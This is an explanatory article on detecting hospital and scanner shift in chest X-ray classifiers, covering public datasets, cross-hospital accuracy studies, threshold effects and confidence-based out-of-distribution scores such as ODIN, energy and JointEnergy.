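# Detecting hospital and scanner shift in chest X-ray classifiers

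## What changes when a chest X-ray classifier moves to another hospital?

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a chest X-ray and outputs a probability for each of several findings, such as edema (fluid in the lungs) or pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and chest wall). Research groups often train one on a single hospital's archive. At another hospital, the images come from different machines and patients, and the classifier may do worse without anybody noticing. Counting its mistakes would reveal the problem, but Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that images in routine use arrive without confirmed labels to check against. Detectors are of interest because they need no diagnosis. A detector is a rule that scores each image by how much it differs from the training data and flags those past a threshold. It looks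 for shift, which is any difference between the images, patients or labels in training and those in use.

Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) describe a typical classifier in *CheXpert*. They shrink each film to 320 × 320 pixels and feed it to DenseNet-121, a 121-layer image-recognition network. The network reduces the film to a list of numbers, called features, which its last layer turns into 14 separate probabilities. These need not add up to one, so a single film can score high for edema, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a pacemaker or tube at once. The network processes one film at a time. Comparisons between hospitals mostly use frontal films because one of the main public collections has no others.

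Each finding needs an operating threshold to turn the classifier's probability into a yes or no. *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a software library of public chest X-ray datasets and classifiers, sets each threshold using held-out films from the classifier's training dataset. It picks the value that maximizes the share of true cases caught minus the share of unaffected films wrongly reported as positive. The threshold stays the same when the classifier moves to another hospital, even if it doesn't suit that hospital.

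### The public datasets

Much of the evidence on shift comes from five collections of chest X-rays. Irvin and colleagues built CheXpert from Stanford Hospital's inpatients and outpatients. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of patients who had a chest film in the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, and includes all their chest films from those years. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, released films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with eight findings, later increased to fourteen in ChestX-ray14. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes the Spanish collection, and *VinDr-CXR* (Nguyen, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes the Vietnamese one.

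| Dataset | Hospital and years | Images (usable frontal films) | Patients | Views | Who or what assigned the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Stanford, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 (191,010) | 65,240 | Frontal and lateral | A rule-based program reading the reports; keeps "uncertain" as a label |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 (243,324) | 65,379 | Frontal and lateral; a third of images from portable examinations | Two rule-based programs, one of them CheXpert's |
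| NIH ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 (112,120) | 30,805 | Frontal only | Text mining of the reports |
| PadChest | San Juan Hospital, Alicante, 2009–2017 | 160,868 (108,722) | 67,625 | Mostly frontal and lateral | Physicians for about a quarter of the reports, a neural network for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi, 2018–2020 | 18,000 (18,000) | No identifiers | Frontal only, adults | Three radiologists per training film; consensus of five per test film |

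Datasets from different hospitals label only partly overlapping sets of findings, so any comparison must first match the labels. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 on NIH films and tested it on films from Stanford and Hanoi. They used twelve findings, eight of which the Stanford labels covered, and had to merge the NIH categories "mass" and "nodule".

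### What can differ, and what an image can reveal

Write X for the image and Y for the findings truly present. The images a hospital produces follow a distribution P(X), which one can split up by diagnosis:

P(X) = Σ P(Y = y) · P(X | Y = y), summed over the possible diagnoses y.

A move to another hospital can change how common each diagnosis is, P(Y), or what films with that diagnosis look like, P(X | Y). A detector that uses only the images, X, can respond to either change only to the extent that it alters P(X). A change in P(Y | X), how likely each diagnosis is for a given image, can leave P(X) unchanged.

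The scanner and its software affect the second factor. *RadEdit* (2023) lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the film among the things that acquisition shift alters. Hospitals also rarely use only one scanner. Nguyen and colleagues name eight manufacturers for the two Hanoi sites. These differences all appear in the pixels, so a detector can in principle pick them up from a single film.

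Some differences between the images come from how the files were prepared rather than from the hospital. For the compressed version of the Boston data, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the grey levels so that each occurs about equally often. They also painted black boxes over text that might identify a patient. Wang and colleagues instead resized their films to 1024 × 1024 pixels and used the display settings stored in each file. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to identify which dataset a film came from, and it was right almost every time. This result is also a reason for caution about shift detectors, because one that separates Boston films from Stanford films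 may be reacting to the file conversion, which would not be present in a live feed from a scanner.

The view is also a matter of technique, but it is strongly linked to how ill the patient is. In a postero-anterior (PA) film, the patient stands and the beam enters through the back. In an antero-posterior (AP) film, the beam enters through the front, often from a mobile machine at the bedside of a patient who cannot stand. The heart is then further from the detector and casts a larger shadow, and Bustos and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on few AP films may report an enlarged heart where there is none. Pleural effusion also looks different when the patient is lying down, because the fluid spreads into a general haze instead of collecting at the bottom with a curved upper edge. In the test sets of Chapagai and colleagues, 38% of the NIH films were AP, compared with 84% of the Stanford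 films with a recorded view and none of the Hanoi films.

Patients differ in age, build and illness. The median ages in the same three test sets were 48, 62 and 52, the last two calculated from partial records. How patients are selected for a dataset matters as much. Johnson and colleagues report that they built MIMIC-CXR from patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department, so it includes many people who went home afterwards, although Rafferty and Rajan describe it as intensive-care data. Differences in anatomy show in the image, as do differences in how a disease appears, for example because one hospital sees it at a later stage. These differences may not stand out from the normal variation between people's chests.

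How common each finding is varies widely between hospitals. Irvin and colleagues count "no finding" in 8.9% of the Stanford training studies, and the same labelling program gives 33.0% in Boston. In the NIH collection, 54% of films carry none of the fourteen listed findings, and in the Hanoi training set 71% have no finding. Edema falls from 26% at Stanford to 12% in Boston and 2% at NIH, and the Hanoi training set has a single case in 15,000 films. If this were the only change, each film at the new hospital would look like some film at the old one, so a detector that scores films one by one would miss the shift, but somebody who looked at a thousand films together could see that the mix was different. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls this "label shift". Others call it "prevalence shift", which is the clearer term because the rules for labelling can change as well.

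An image does not show which labelling rules were applied to it. Suppose a radiologist writes that she "cannot exclude pneumothorax". Irvin and colleagues' Stanford program labels the case uncertain. The NIH rules discard uncertain mentions, so the film counts as free of pneumothorax. In Hanoi, radiologists labelled the films directly, without using reports or clinical information. The film is the same in all three cases, and so is the distribution of images, P(X), but a classifier that is right under one rule can be wrong under another. A labelling program can also become less accurate when it moves to another hospital. On Stanford reports, the Stanford program recognised uncertain mentions of atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) with an F1 score of 0.936, where F1 combines the share of flagged mentions that are right with the share of true ones found. On Boston reports it scored 0.400, though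 on only 17 uncertain cases.

Researchers disagree about how much of the poor transfer between X-ray datasets comes from the labels and how much from the images. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that it comes from a shift in the labels, not the images. If they are even half right, detectors that use only the image cannot warn of a good part of the problem. Rafferty and Rajan attribute more of it to scanners, protocols and processing. Public data make it hard to separate these causes because nearly every dataset has its own scanners and its own labelling method. Chapagai and colleagues' classifier ranked films better in Hanoi than at its training hospital, which they attribute to cleaner labels.

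### Unfamiliar, wrong, or merely different on average

Shifts also differ in size. A far-shift is a large change, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest classifier. The raw Hanoi archives, for example, contained wrongly tagged X-rays of other body parts, along with children's films and side views. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to remove these, and human readers later removed some that it missed. A near-shift is a small change, typically a frontal adult chest film from another hospital. Side views and children's films fall somewhere between. A detector that reliably flags knee X-rays may still be unable to distinguish Boston chest films from Stanford ones.

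Detecting unfamiliar images is also easily confused with detecting wrong predictions. The first task is to judge whether a film resembles the training films, and the second is to judge whether the classifier's answer is right. A classifier can correctly read an effusion on a film that looks unfamiliar because it came from a new scanner, and it often makes errors on familiar films. When Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 reported a finding on a test film from NIH, where its training films also came from, the label agreed only 36% of the time. Some of the disagreements will be errors in the labels, but no measure of unfamiliarity would have caught the rest. An error that neither the detector nor the classifier's own confidence marks as doubtful is called a silent failure.

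The third task is to detect a change across a whole stream of images, for example by comparing this month's films with a reference set. This comparison gives no information about any one patient, but it can detect changes too slight to show in a single film, including a change in how common a disease is. Finding the cause is harder. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a new scanner and a change in disease frequency can affect the classifier's outputs in much the same way, although they need different remedies. Recalibrating the outputs often corrects for a change in frequency if nothing else has changed.

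### Ten films, scored

Most results on detectors are reported as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. There are two kinds of AUROC here, and they measure different things. The films below are invented, five from the training hospital and five from a new one. The classifier gives each film a probability of pleural effusion and reports an effusion if the probability is above 0.5. The detector scores how strange each film is.

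| Film | Hospital | Effusion present | Classifier's probability | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Training | Yes | 0.90 | 10 |
| B | Training | Yes | 0.60 | 30 |
| C | Training | No | 0.40 | 20 |
| D | Training | No | 0.20 | 50 |
| E | Training | No | 0.10 | 15 |
| F | New | Yes | 0.45 | 25 |
| G | New | Yes | 0.25 | 40 |
| H | New | No | 0.30 | 48 |
| I | New | No | 0.15 | 80 |
| J | New | No | 0.05 | 72 |

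Classification AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random film with the finding above a random film without it. The training hospital has two films with effusion and three without, which makes six pairs. The classifier orders all six correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. At the new hospital it orders five of six correctly, because G ranks below H, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC falls only modestly, but the classifier now misses both effusions, having caught both at the training hospital, because the operating threshold is still 0.5 and no film at the new hospital reaches it. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't reflect the fact that they have all fallen.

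Detection AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random shifted film as more unusual than a random familiar one. Pairing every shifted film with every familiar film here gives 25 pairs. The shifted film scores higher in 21 of them, so the detection AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5.

The detector needs its own threshold for raising an alarm. At a threshold of 45, it flags three of the five new films (H, I and J) and the familiar film D. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar films flagged, here one in five. A threshold of 55 removes the false alarm but catches only I and J, while a threshold of 22 catches all five new films but flags two familiar ones. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a department that takes 200 films a day would get about ten false alarms daily before anything had shifted.

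At the threshold of 45, the detector flags four films, all of which the classifier read correctly. It doesn't flag F and G, the two effusions the classifier missed. The AUROC for detecting misread films, calculated by pairing each of the two misread films with each of the eight others, is 7 out of 16, or 0.44, which is slightly worse than guessing. The same scores would work fairly well for monitoring the whole stream, since they average 25 at the training hospital and 53 at the new one, but the average at the new hospital would still be 53 if the classifier had caught both effusions.

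## How far does accuracy fall at a new hospital or on a new scanner?

In most published tests, a chest X-ray classifier's AUROC falls by 0 to about 0.15 at another hospital. In one large 2025 comparison, however, many classifiers ranked films from other hospitals no better than chance. Performance at the operating threshold tends to fall more than ranking performance, so a classifier can keep most of its AUROC and still miss most cases of a disease.

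### Learning from the hospital instead of the lungs

Much of the concern about accuracy at new hospitals goes back to *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one DenseNet-121 on NIH X-rays, one on Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, then tested each on held-out X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and on X-rays from other hospitals.

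| Trained on | Internal AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The internal result was significantly better in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions are the single-hospital classifiers in Indiana, where only 39 films showed pneumonia, so a real loss of several hundredths could easily have gone undetected.

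The classifier trained on both hospitals had by far the highest AUROC, 0.931, when films from the two hospitals were tested together. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai films alone and 0.733 on the NIH films alone, about the same as the classifiers trained at one hospital. The higher combined score comes entirely from comparing films across the two hospitals. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of films had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at NIH. Zech and colleagues attribute the gap to sicker patients and to a labelling program that counted possible pneumonia as positive. With rates so far apart, a rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, reaches an AUROC of 0.861.

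A network can learn much the same rule without anyone intending it. It first has to tell the hospitals apart, which is easy. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify where a film came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH films and 99.98% of Mount Sinai films. One clue is the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 patches, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

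Training then rewards the network for using what it has recognised. It pushes the network's probabilities towards the labels, and the best available probability combines what the lungs show with how common pneumonia is at that hospital:

odds of pneumonia = (how much likelier this lung appearance is with pneumonia than without) × (odds of pneumonia at the hospital)

The second factor is 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so if a film from each hospital shows identical lungs, the Mount Sinai film should get odds about 43 times higher. A network that learns this adjustment makes fewer errors on its training films and on test films from the same two hospitals. The adjustment has no basis in Indiana. If a film there happens to look more like one training hospital's films than the other's, the network raises or lowers the film's predicted probability for a reason unrelated to the patient.

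To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on both hospitals together | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
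| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the classifier did as well in Indiana as on the internal test. With rates of 9% and 1%, which Zech and colleagues call a tenfold difference, the internal score rose by 0.12 and the Indiana score was lower. The rule that uses only the hospital would score 0.71 in that cohort and 0.50 in the balanced one. This is good evidence that unequal rates inflate the internal score, but weaker evidence that they make the classifier worse elsewhere, because the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap (0.55 to 0.75 in the unequal cohort, 0.65 to 0.82 in the balanced one). Some of the apparent fall in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore due to an inflated internal score.

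A classifier trained at a single hospital can't use this cue, but it may find a similar one within that hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable films taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, whose images the archive stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). A classifier that associates pneumonia with one make of machine will make errors at a hospital that uses the same make for outpatients. These results don't show that a detector would notice the new hospital, because the network that identified hospitals had learned from examples of each, and a detector usually has examples from only one.

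### Mild losses in most studies, near-chance results in one

Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, extended the comparison to four public datasets. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each and averaged its AUROC over eight findings. The classifier trained on the same dataset had the best average on every test set, but the gap between it and the others varied considerably. On Stanford films, the Boston classifier scored 0.04 below the Stanford one and the NIH classifier 0.12 below. Comparing classifiers on the same films is fairer than comparing one classifier's scores across hospitals, because some hospitals' films are harder to read.

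Having radiologists read the same films makes it clearer how much the films' difficulty matters. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) tested eight classifiers, which different teams had trained on Stanford films, on 420 films from NIH. They scored yes-or-no answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference diagnosis and 0 for chance. The classifiers averaged 0.570 at Stanford and 0.578 at NIH, so there was no overall loss. For cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), their score fell from 0.643 to 0.517, but the radiologists' score also fell, from 0.566 to 0.492. Different radiologists read the two sets. The NIH set also doesn't represent an ordinary day's films, because it contained at least 50 cases of each finding by its original labels.

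Recent results are mostly in the same range. The AUROC of Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 fell from 0.857 at NIH to 0.824 at Stanford on the eight findings that both label sets cover. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial classifier trained on films from one Bangkok hospital. Its mean AUROC was 0.994 there and 0.970 on 5,992 films from 13 hospitals across Thailand. Several of the authors work for the company that makes the classifier, but radiologists had checked the labels of both test sets, which is not true of most of these studies.

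Rafferty and Rajan got quite different results when they trained seven network architectures on each of four datasets and tested every trained model on all four. They used only PA films, which removes the difference between standing and bedside views, and averaged over six labels: pneumonia, pneumothorax, cardiomegaly, lung cancer, pleural effusion and "no finding". The table shows some of their AUROCs beside the earlier ones. PadChest comes from Alicante.

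| Trained at → tested at | Pooch and colleagues, DenseNet-121 | Rafferty and Rajan, DenseNet-161 | Rafferty and Rajan, range over seven networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston → Boston | 0.828 | 0.879 | 0.760–0.893 |
| Boston → Stanford | 0.763 | 0.501 | 0.498–0.582 |
| Boston → NIH | 0.801 | 0.478 | 0.475–0.741 |
| Boston → Alicante | 0.823 | 0.490 | 0.485–0.860 |
| Stanford → Stanford | 0.804 | 0.848 | 0.742–0.848 |
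| Stanford → Boston | 0.786 | 0.561 | 0.561–0.696 |
| NIH → NIH | 0.834 | 0.921 | 0.869–0.921 |
| NIH → Stanford | 0.682 | 0.516 | 0.484–0.538 |
| NIH → Alicante | 0.793 | 0.723 | 0.723–0.895 |
| Alicante → Alicante | 0.830 | 0.944 | 0.923–0.944 |
| Alicante → Stanford | 0.676 | 0.646 | 0.533–0.646 |
| Alicante → NIH | 0.729 | 0.814 | 0.806–0.830 |

Of the 84 external results, 44 are below 0.6, where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing. But the classifiers trained in Alicante scored only about 0.12 lower at NIH, despite the change of country, language and labelling method.

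In these data, how distinctive a hospital's films look is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier will lose there. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to name a film's dataset, and it recognised at least 99.9% of the films from Boston, NIH and Alicante, but 89.7% of those from Stanford. Classifiers from elsewhere nevertheless did worst on Stanford's films. Every NIH-trained network scored 0.72 or better at ranking Alicante's films, even though those were almost perfectly recognisable.

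### Why the studies disagree

Poor labels are an obvious possible explanation. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 films each from Boston and Stanford, and the radiologists agreed with the dataset's label only 49% to 59% of the time. At least one radiologist disagreed with the label on 70 of the Stanford films, and the original written report supported the radiologist on 64 of these, so the labelling program had evidently misread many reports. The sample had equal numbers from each category, so these aren't error rates for the whole collections, but errors on a similar scale would lower every AUROC in the table.

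Labelling differences are a poor explanation for the result between Boston and Stanford. The same program labelled both datasets, and networks trained on Stanford's labels could predict them on other Stanford films with an AUROC of up to 0.848. Pooch and colleagues also used the two datasets' own labels, and their AUROC fell by only a few hundredths. Cohen and colleagues' view that poor transfer comes from the labels is more plausible for a pair such as NIH and Stanford, where the labelling rules differ.

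Rafferty and Rajan's internal scores may be too high because of how they selected films. Before setting aside the test films, they thinned out the more common categories by one-sided selection, which drops redundant examples and those close to the border between categories. Their test sets therefore probably contain fewer borderline cases than a hospital would see. That would fit their high internal scores, such as 0.944 in Alicante, where Pooch and colleagues had 0.830, although the two studies also used different findings. It can't explain external scores near 0.5, because the external test films were thinned the same way. The thinning also left much less to learn from, with only 14,180 Stanford films for training and testing together, compared with the 191,229 that Pooch and colleagues used.

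A mismatch in image preparation is another possible explanation. If two datasets encode grey levels differently, a network may respond mostly to overall brightness and hardly at all to disease. But Pooch and colleagues found that Boston and Stanford films have similar grey levels, so this problem should affect that pair least. Some of Rafferty and Rajan's Stanford-trained networks also ranked Alicante films very well, at up to 0.880, which seems unlikely if something had gone badly wrong with the Stanford images.

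The variation between networks suggests that the training itself affects accuracy at a new hospital. Of the networks trained in Boston and tested in Alicante, ResNet-101 scored 0.860 and DenseNet-161 scored 0.490 on the same films and labels. Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pair of datasets matters more than the architecture. This holds when Stanford is the test hospital, where every network did badly, but not for Boston and Alicante. They also used a single random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), so an unlucky run would look the same as an unsuitable architecture.

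Other work confirms that training choices can determine whether a classifier transfers. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, trained two classifiers on the same 28,673 films. One learned from yes-or-no labels for each disease, and the other learned from boxes radiologists drew around each lesion. They did about equally well on films from the training hospital. For fractures, the first had an AUROC of 0.93 there but only 0.51 on NIH films and 0.55 on films from Alicante, while the second reached 0.67 and 0.78 on those two sets. The two also differed in architecture and image size, so the boxes may not explain the whole difference. Adding 179,919 Stanford films to the first classifier's training data didn't solve the problem, and its AUROC for nodules on the Alicante films dropped from 0.66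 to 0.55.

Other studies also report near-chance results, but for particular findings. Luo and colleagues' first classifier was near chance on fractures in Alicante but still scored 0.95 for pleural effusion and 0.91 for cardiomegaly there. An average of 0.5 over six labels means that the classifier also failed on large, easily visible findings, and nothing in the other studies suggests that this is normal. Repeating the six-label experiment with several seeds and without the thinning would show how much of the failure comes from the training recipe. For now, the smaller losses seem a better guide to what is typical, since several groups found them using different networks and labels.

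### A change of scanner alone

In comparisons between hospitals, the scanner, the patients and the labelling all change together. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, came closer to isolating the scanner. They split the PA films in PadChest by manufacturer, Philips or IDC, trained pneumonia classifiers on one make and tested them on the other. They trained three architectures with three random seeds each in both directions, for a total of 18 classifiers. To keep the patients comparable, they selected test films from the unfamiliar scanner with the same mix of age groups and pneumonia as those from the familiar one. This left 2,542 IDC films and 6,179 Philips films.

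The measure was average precision, which summarises how many of the films ranked highest really show pneumonia. It fell substantially on Philips films, but rose when classifiers trained on Philips films were tested on films from the IDC scanner, which they had never encountered. The most likely reason is that pneumonia is easier to see, or at least easier to classify, on this hospital's IDC films. A detector that responds to the change of scanner could raise an alarm in both directions, even though the classifier improved in one of them.

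Stammel and colleagues also tried to predict these changes without diagnosed films from the other scanner. They trained a generative model on PadChest images from both makes, along with the scanner and the patient's recorded sex. The model reduces a film to hidden values, which should capture the patient's anatomy. It then rebuilds the image from those values with the scanner switched, to estimate how the film would have looked on the other machine. The simulated film keeps the original's diagnosis, so one can test the classifier on simulated films and measure the change in its performance.

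The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change for every architecture on both scanners. Across the 18 classifiers, simulated and real changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for image sharpening, the best of the simple distortions. On Philips films, the mean error in predicted average precision was 0.017, less than half that of any simple distortion. On IDC films it was 0.032, and plain blurring did just as well.

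The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the classifiers moved to a harder scanner and nine to an easier one, and separating these two groups is enough to produce a high correlation. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the changes, was 0.49. Ranking all nine falls below all nine rises, and guessing the order within each group, would give about 0.53. The simulation therefore seems to have predicted whether performance would rise or fall on each scanner, but not which of the nine classifiers would change most. It also has to learn from images taken on the new scanner, though these need no diagnoses.

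Rajpurkar and colleagues tested an acquisition shift in which the patients and diagnoses stayed the same. A physician photographed 668 Stanford X-rays from a computer screen with a smartphone, which added glare, odd angles and moiré patterns. All eight classifiers did significantly worse on the photographs, but the average loss was only 0.016 in AUROC and 0.036 in the Matthews coefficient. Although the changes to the images were easy to see, these losses were smaller than many of those other classifiers have shown when moved between hospitals.

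### Why ranking can survive when thresholds fail

In the ten-film example, the classifier kept most of its AUROC but missed both effusions at the new hospital because their probabilities had fallen below the operating threshold. To see how much such a drop can reduce accuracy, suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for films without effusion and 2 for films with it. The AUROC is then Φ(2/√2) = 0.92, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a threshold of 1, the classifier detects 84% of the effusions (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 84% of the other films (its specificity).

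Now suppose a new scanner produces slightly darker images and every score drops by 1. The films stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But the scores for films with effusions are now centred on the threshold, so the classifier detects only 50% of effusions, while specificity rises to 98%. If the scores had risen by 1 instead, the classifier would have detected 98% of effusions but wrongly reported effusions in half of the healthy patients. Resetting the threshold with some labelled local films would fix either problem, but it would not help a classifier that no longer ranked the films correctly.

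In practice, a classifier's scores can shift up or down at a new hospital. Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet-161 network from Alicante still had an AUROC of 0.81 on NIH films, but with its original thresholds, its average specificity fell from 0.72 to 0.12, so it reported disease in nearly everybody. Chapagai and colleagues found the opposite shift for edema at Stanford, where their DenseNet-121 detected under 1% of cases despite an AUROC above 0.82. The same classifier's scores can also shift in different directions for different findings, so a single correction for the whole hospital is unlikely to work.

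A high AUROC can also hide a loss of ranking accuracy. In the Thai study, sensitivity fell from 92% to 82% at the 13 other hospitals, and Chamveha and colleagues attribute this to the position of the threshold, since the AUROC was still 0.970. If the scores had only shifted downward, specificity should have risen, but it also fell, from 98.6% to 95.9%. The share of wrongly ordered pairs (one minus the AUROC) rose fivefold, from 0.6% to 3.0%. Pooling the hospitals could account for part of this, if the threshold was too high for some and too low for others.

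Disease frequency also affects the share of positive reports that are correct. Zech and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test set so that the classifier would catch 95% of pneumonias. With the Mount Sinai classifier, 48% of positive reports were correct at Mount Sinai, against 1.4% at NIH. Most of that drop comes from the lower frequency of pneumonia at NIH, which would have reduced the figure to about 2% even if the classifier had kept the specificity it had at Mount Sinai. The difference in frequency alone would not have changed the AUROC.

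## How do confidence and ensemble scores work, and what do they notice?

The simplest detectors need only the classifier's outputs. A confidence score measures how decisive those outputs are, and the detector flags an X-ray when the score is low. This relies on classifiers being less decisive about images unlike their training images, which is often true but not guaranteed. Ensemble scores measure how much the outputs of several classifiers differ. Researchers developed most of these scores on photographs, which usually belong to exactly one category each. Chest X-rays often show several findings or none, so some of the scores need adapting.

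### Four scores from one set of outputs

Before it produces probabilities, a network computes a raw number for each category, called a logit. Write f₁ to f_K for the logits of K categories. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

S_i = exp(f_i / T) / Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, which is 1 during training. The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, called the maximum softmax probability. If it is low, no category stands out and the detector flags the image.

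Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, extended this score with a method they called ODIN. It first changes the image x slightly, to make the classifier more confident in its top category:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S_max(x))

ODIN uses the gradient ∇ to find the direction of change in each pixel that raises the top probability, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. It runs the classifier on the changed image and takes the largest softmax probability at a high temperature, for example 1,000. The change tends to raise confidence more on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups easier to separate. To a first approximation, log S_max rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, so ODIN's score depends on both the classifier's initial confidence and how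 sensitive its output is to the pixels.

In one test on small photographs, Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. With the maximum softmax probability, 34.7% of unfamiliar images also passed, compared with 4.3% with ODIN. The researchers chose T and ε using 1,000 images from the same unfamiliar dataset. A hospital could not do this for a scanner it has never seen, but they report that the choice of tuning images made little difference.

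The maximum logit is a simpler score still, the largest f_i without conversion to a probability. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) used it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. They argued that a classifier with hundreds of similar categories divides its probability among them, so the top probability can be low even on a familiar image. With a classifier for 365 kinds of scene, the maximum logit raised the average detection AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Most of that gain came from artificial noise, blobs and textures. On photographs of other kinds of scene, which are more like a near-shift, the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

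The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combines all the logits:

energy score = T · log Σ_j exp(f_j / T)

They define energy itself with the opposite sign, so a high score here means a familiar image. At T = 1, the scores have a simple relationship:

log S_max = f_max − energy score

The softmax probability therefore depends only on the difference between the top logit and the energy score. If every logit falls by the same amount, the probability stays the same. The table shows this for two invented images and three categories.

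| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | The same at T = 10 | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.415 | 5 | 5.07 |
| 2, −1, −2 | 0.936 | 0.415 | 2 | 2.07 |

Liu and colleagues give an example in which a familiar photograph and an unfamiliar one had softmax probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, using the energy score instead of the softmax probability reduced the share that passed as familiar from 51% to 33%, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The average detection AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and the softmax probability had a slightly higher AUROC on photographs of house numbers.

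### When every finding has its own probability

A chest X-ray classifier usually converts each finding's logit into a separate probability with the sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), rather than using a softmax across findings. If every probability is near zero, the classifier has high confidence that each finding is absent. That output is correct for a normal chest, but a knee X-ray could also produce it because a knee shows no pleural effusion or pneumothorax, so a confidence score could miss the difference between the two images.

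There are three common ways to adapt the scores, and they treat a normal film quite differently. The first measures how far each probability lies from its operating threshold and averages over the findings. The second takes the largest logit. The third is JointEnergy, which Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*. It adds up a separate energy term for each finding:

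JointEnergy = Σ_i log(1 + exp(f_i))

Each term is close to zero if the finding is clearly absent and close to the logit if it is clearly present. The table applies all three to invented films, using logits for effusion, edema and pneumothorax and a threshold of 0.5 throughout. A higher score means a more familiar film.

| Film | Logits | Probabilities | Mean distance from threshold | Maximum logit | JointEnergy |
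|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear effusion | 3, −2, −4 | 0.95, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 3 | 3.19 |
| Doubtful effusion | 0.2, −1, −2 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 1.24 |
| Normal chest | −4, −5, −5 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | −4 | 0.03 |
| Knee | −4, −5, −5 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | −4 | 0.03 |

Distance from the threshold ranks the normal film as the most familiar of the chest films. The other two scores rank it as the least familiar, well below the doubtful effusion. None of the three scores can separate the normal chest film from the knee film, because their logits are the same.

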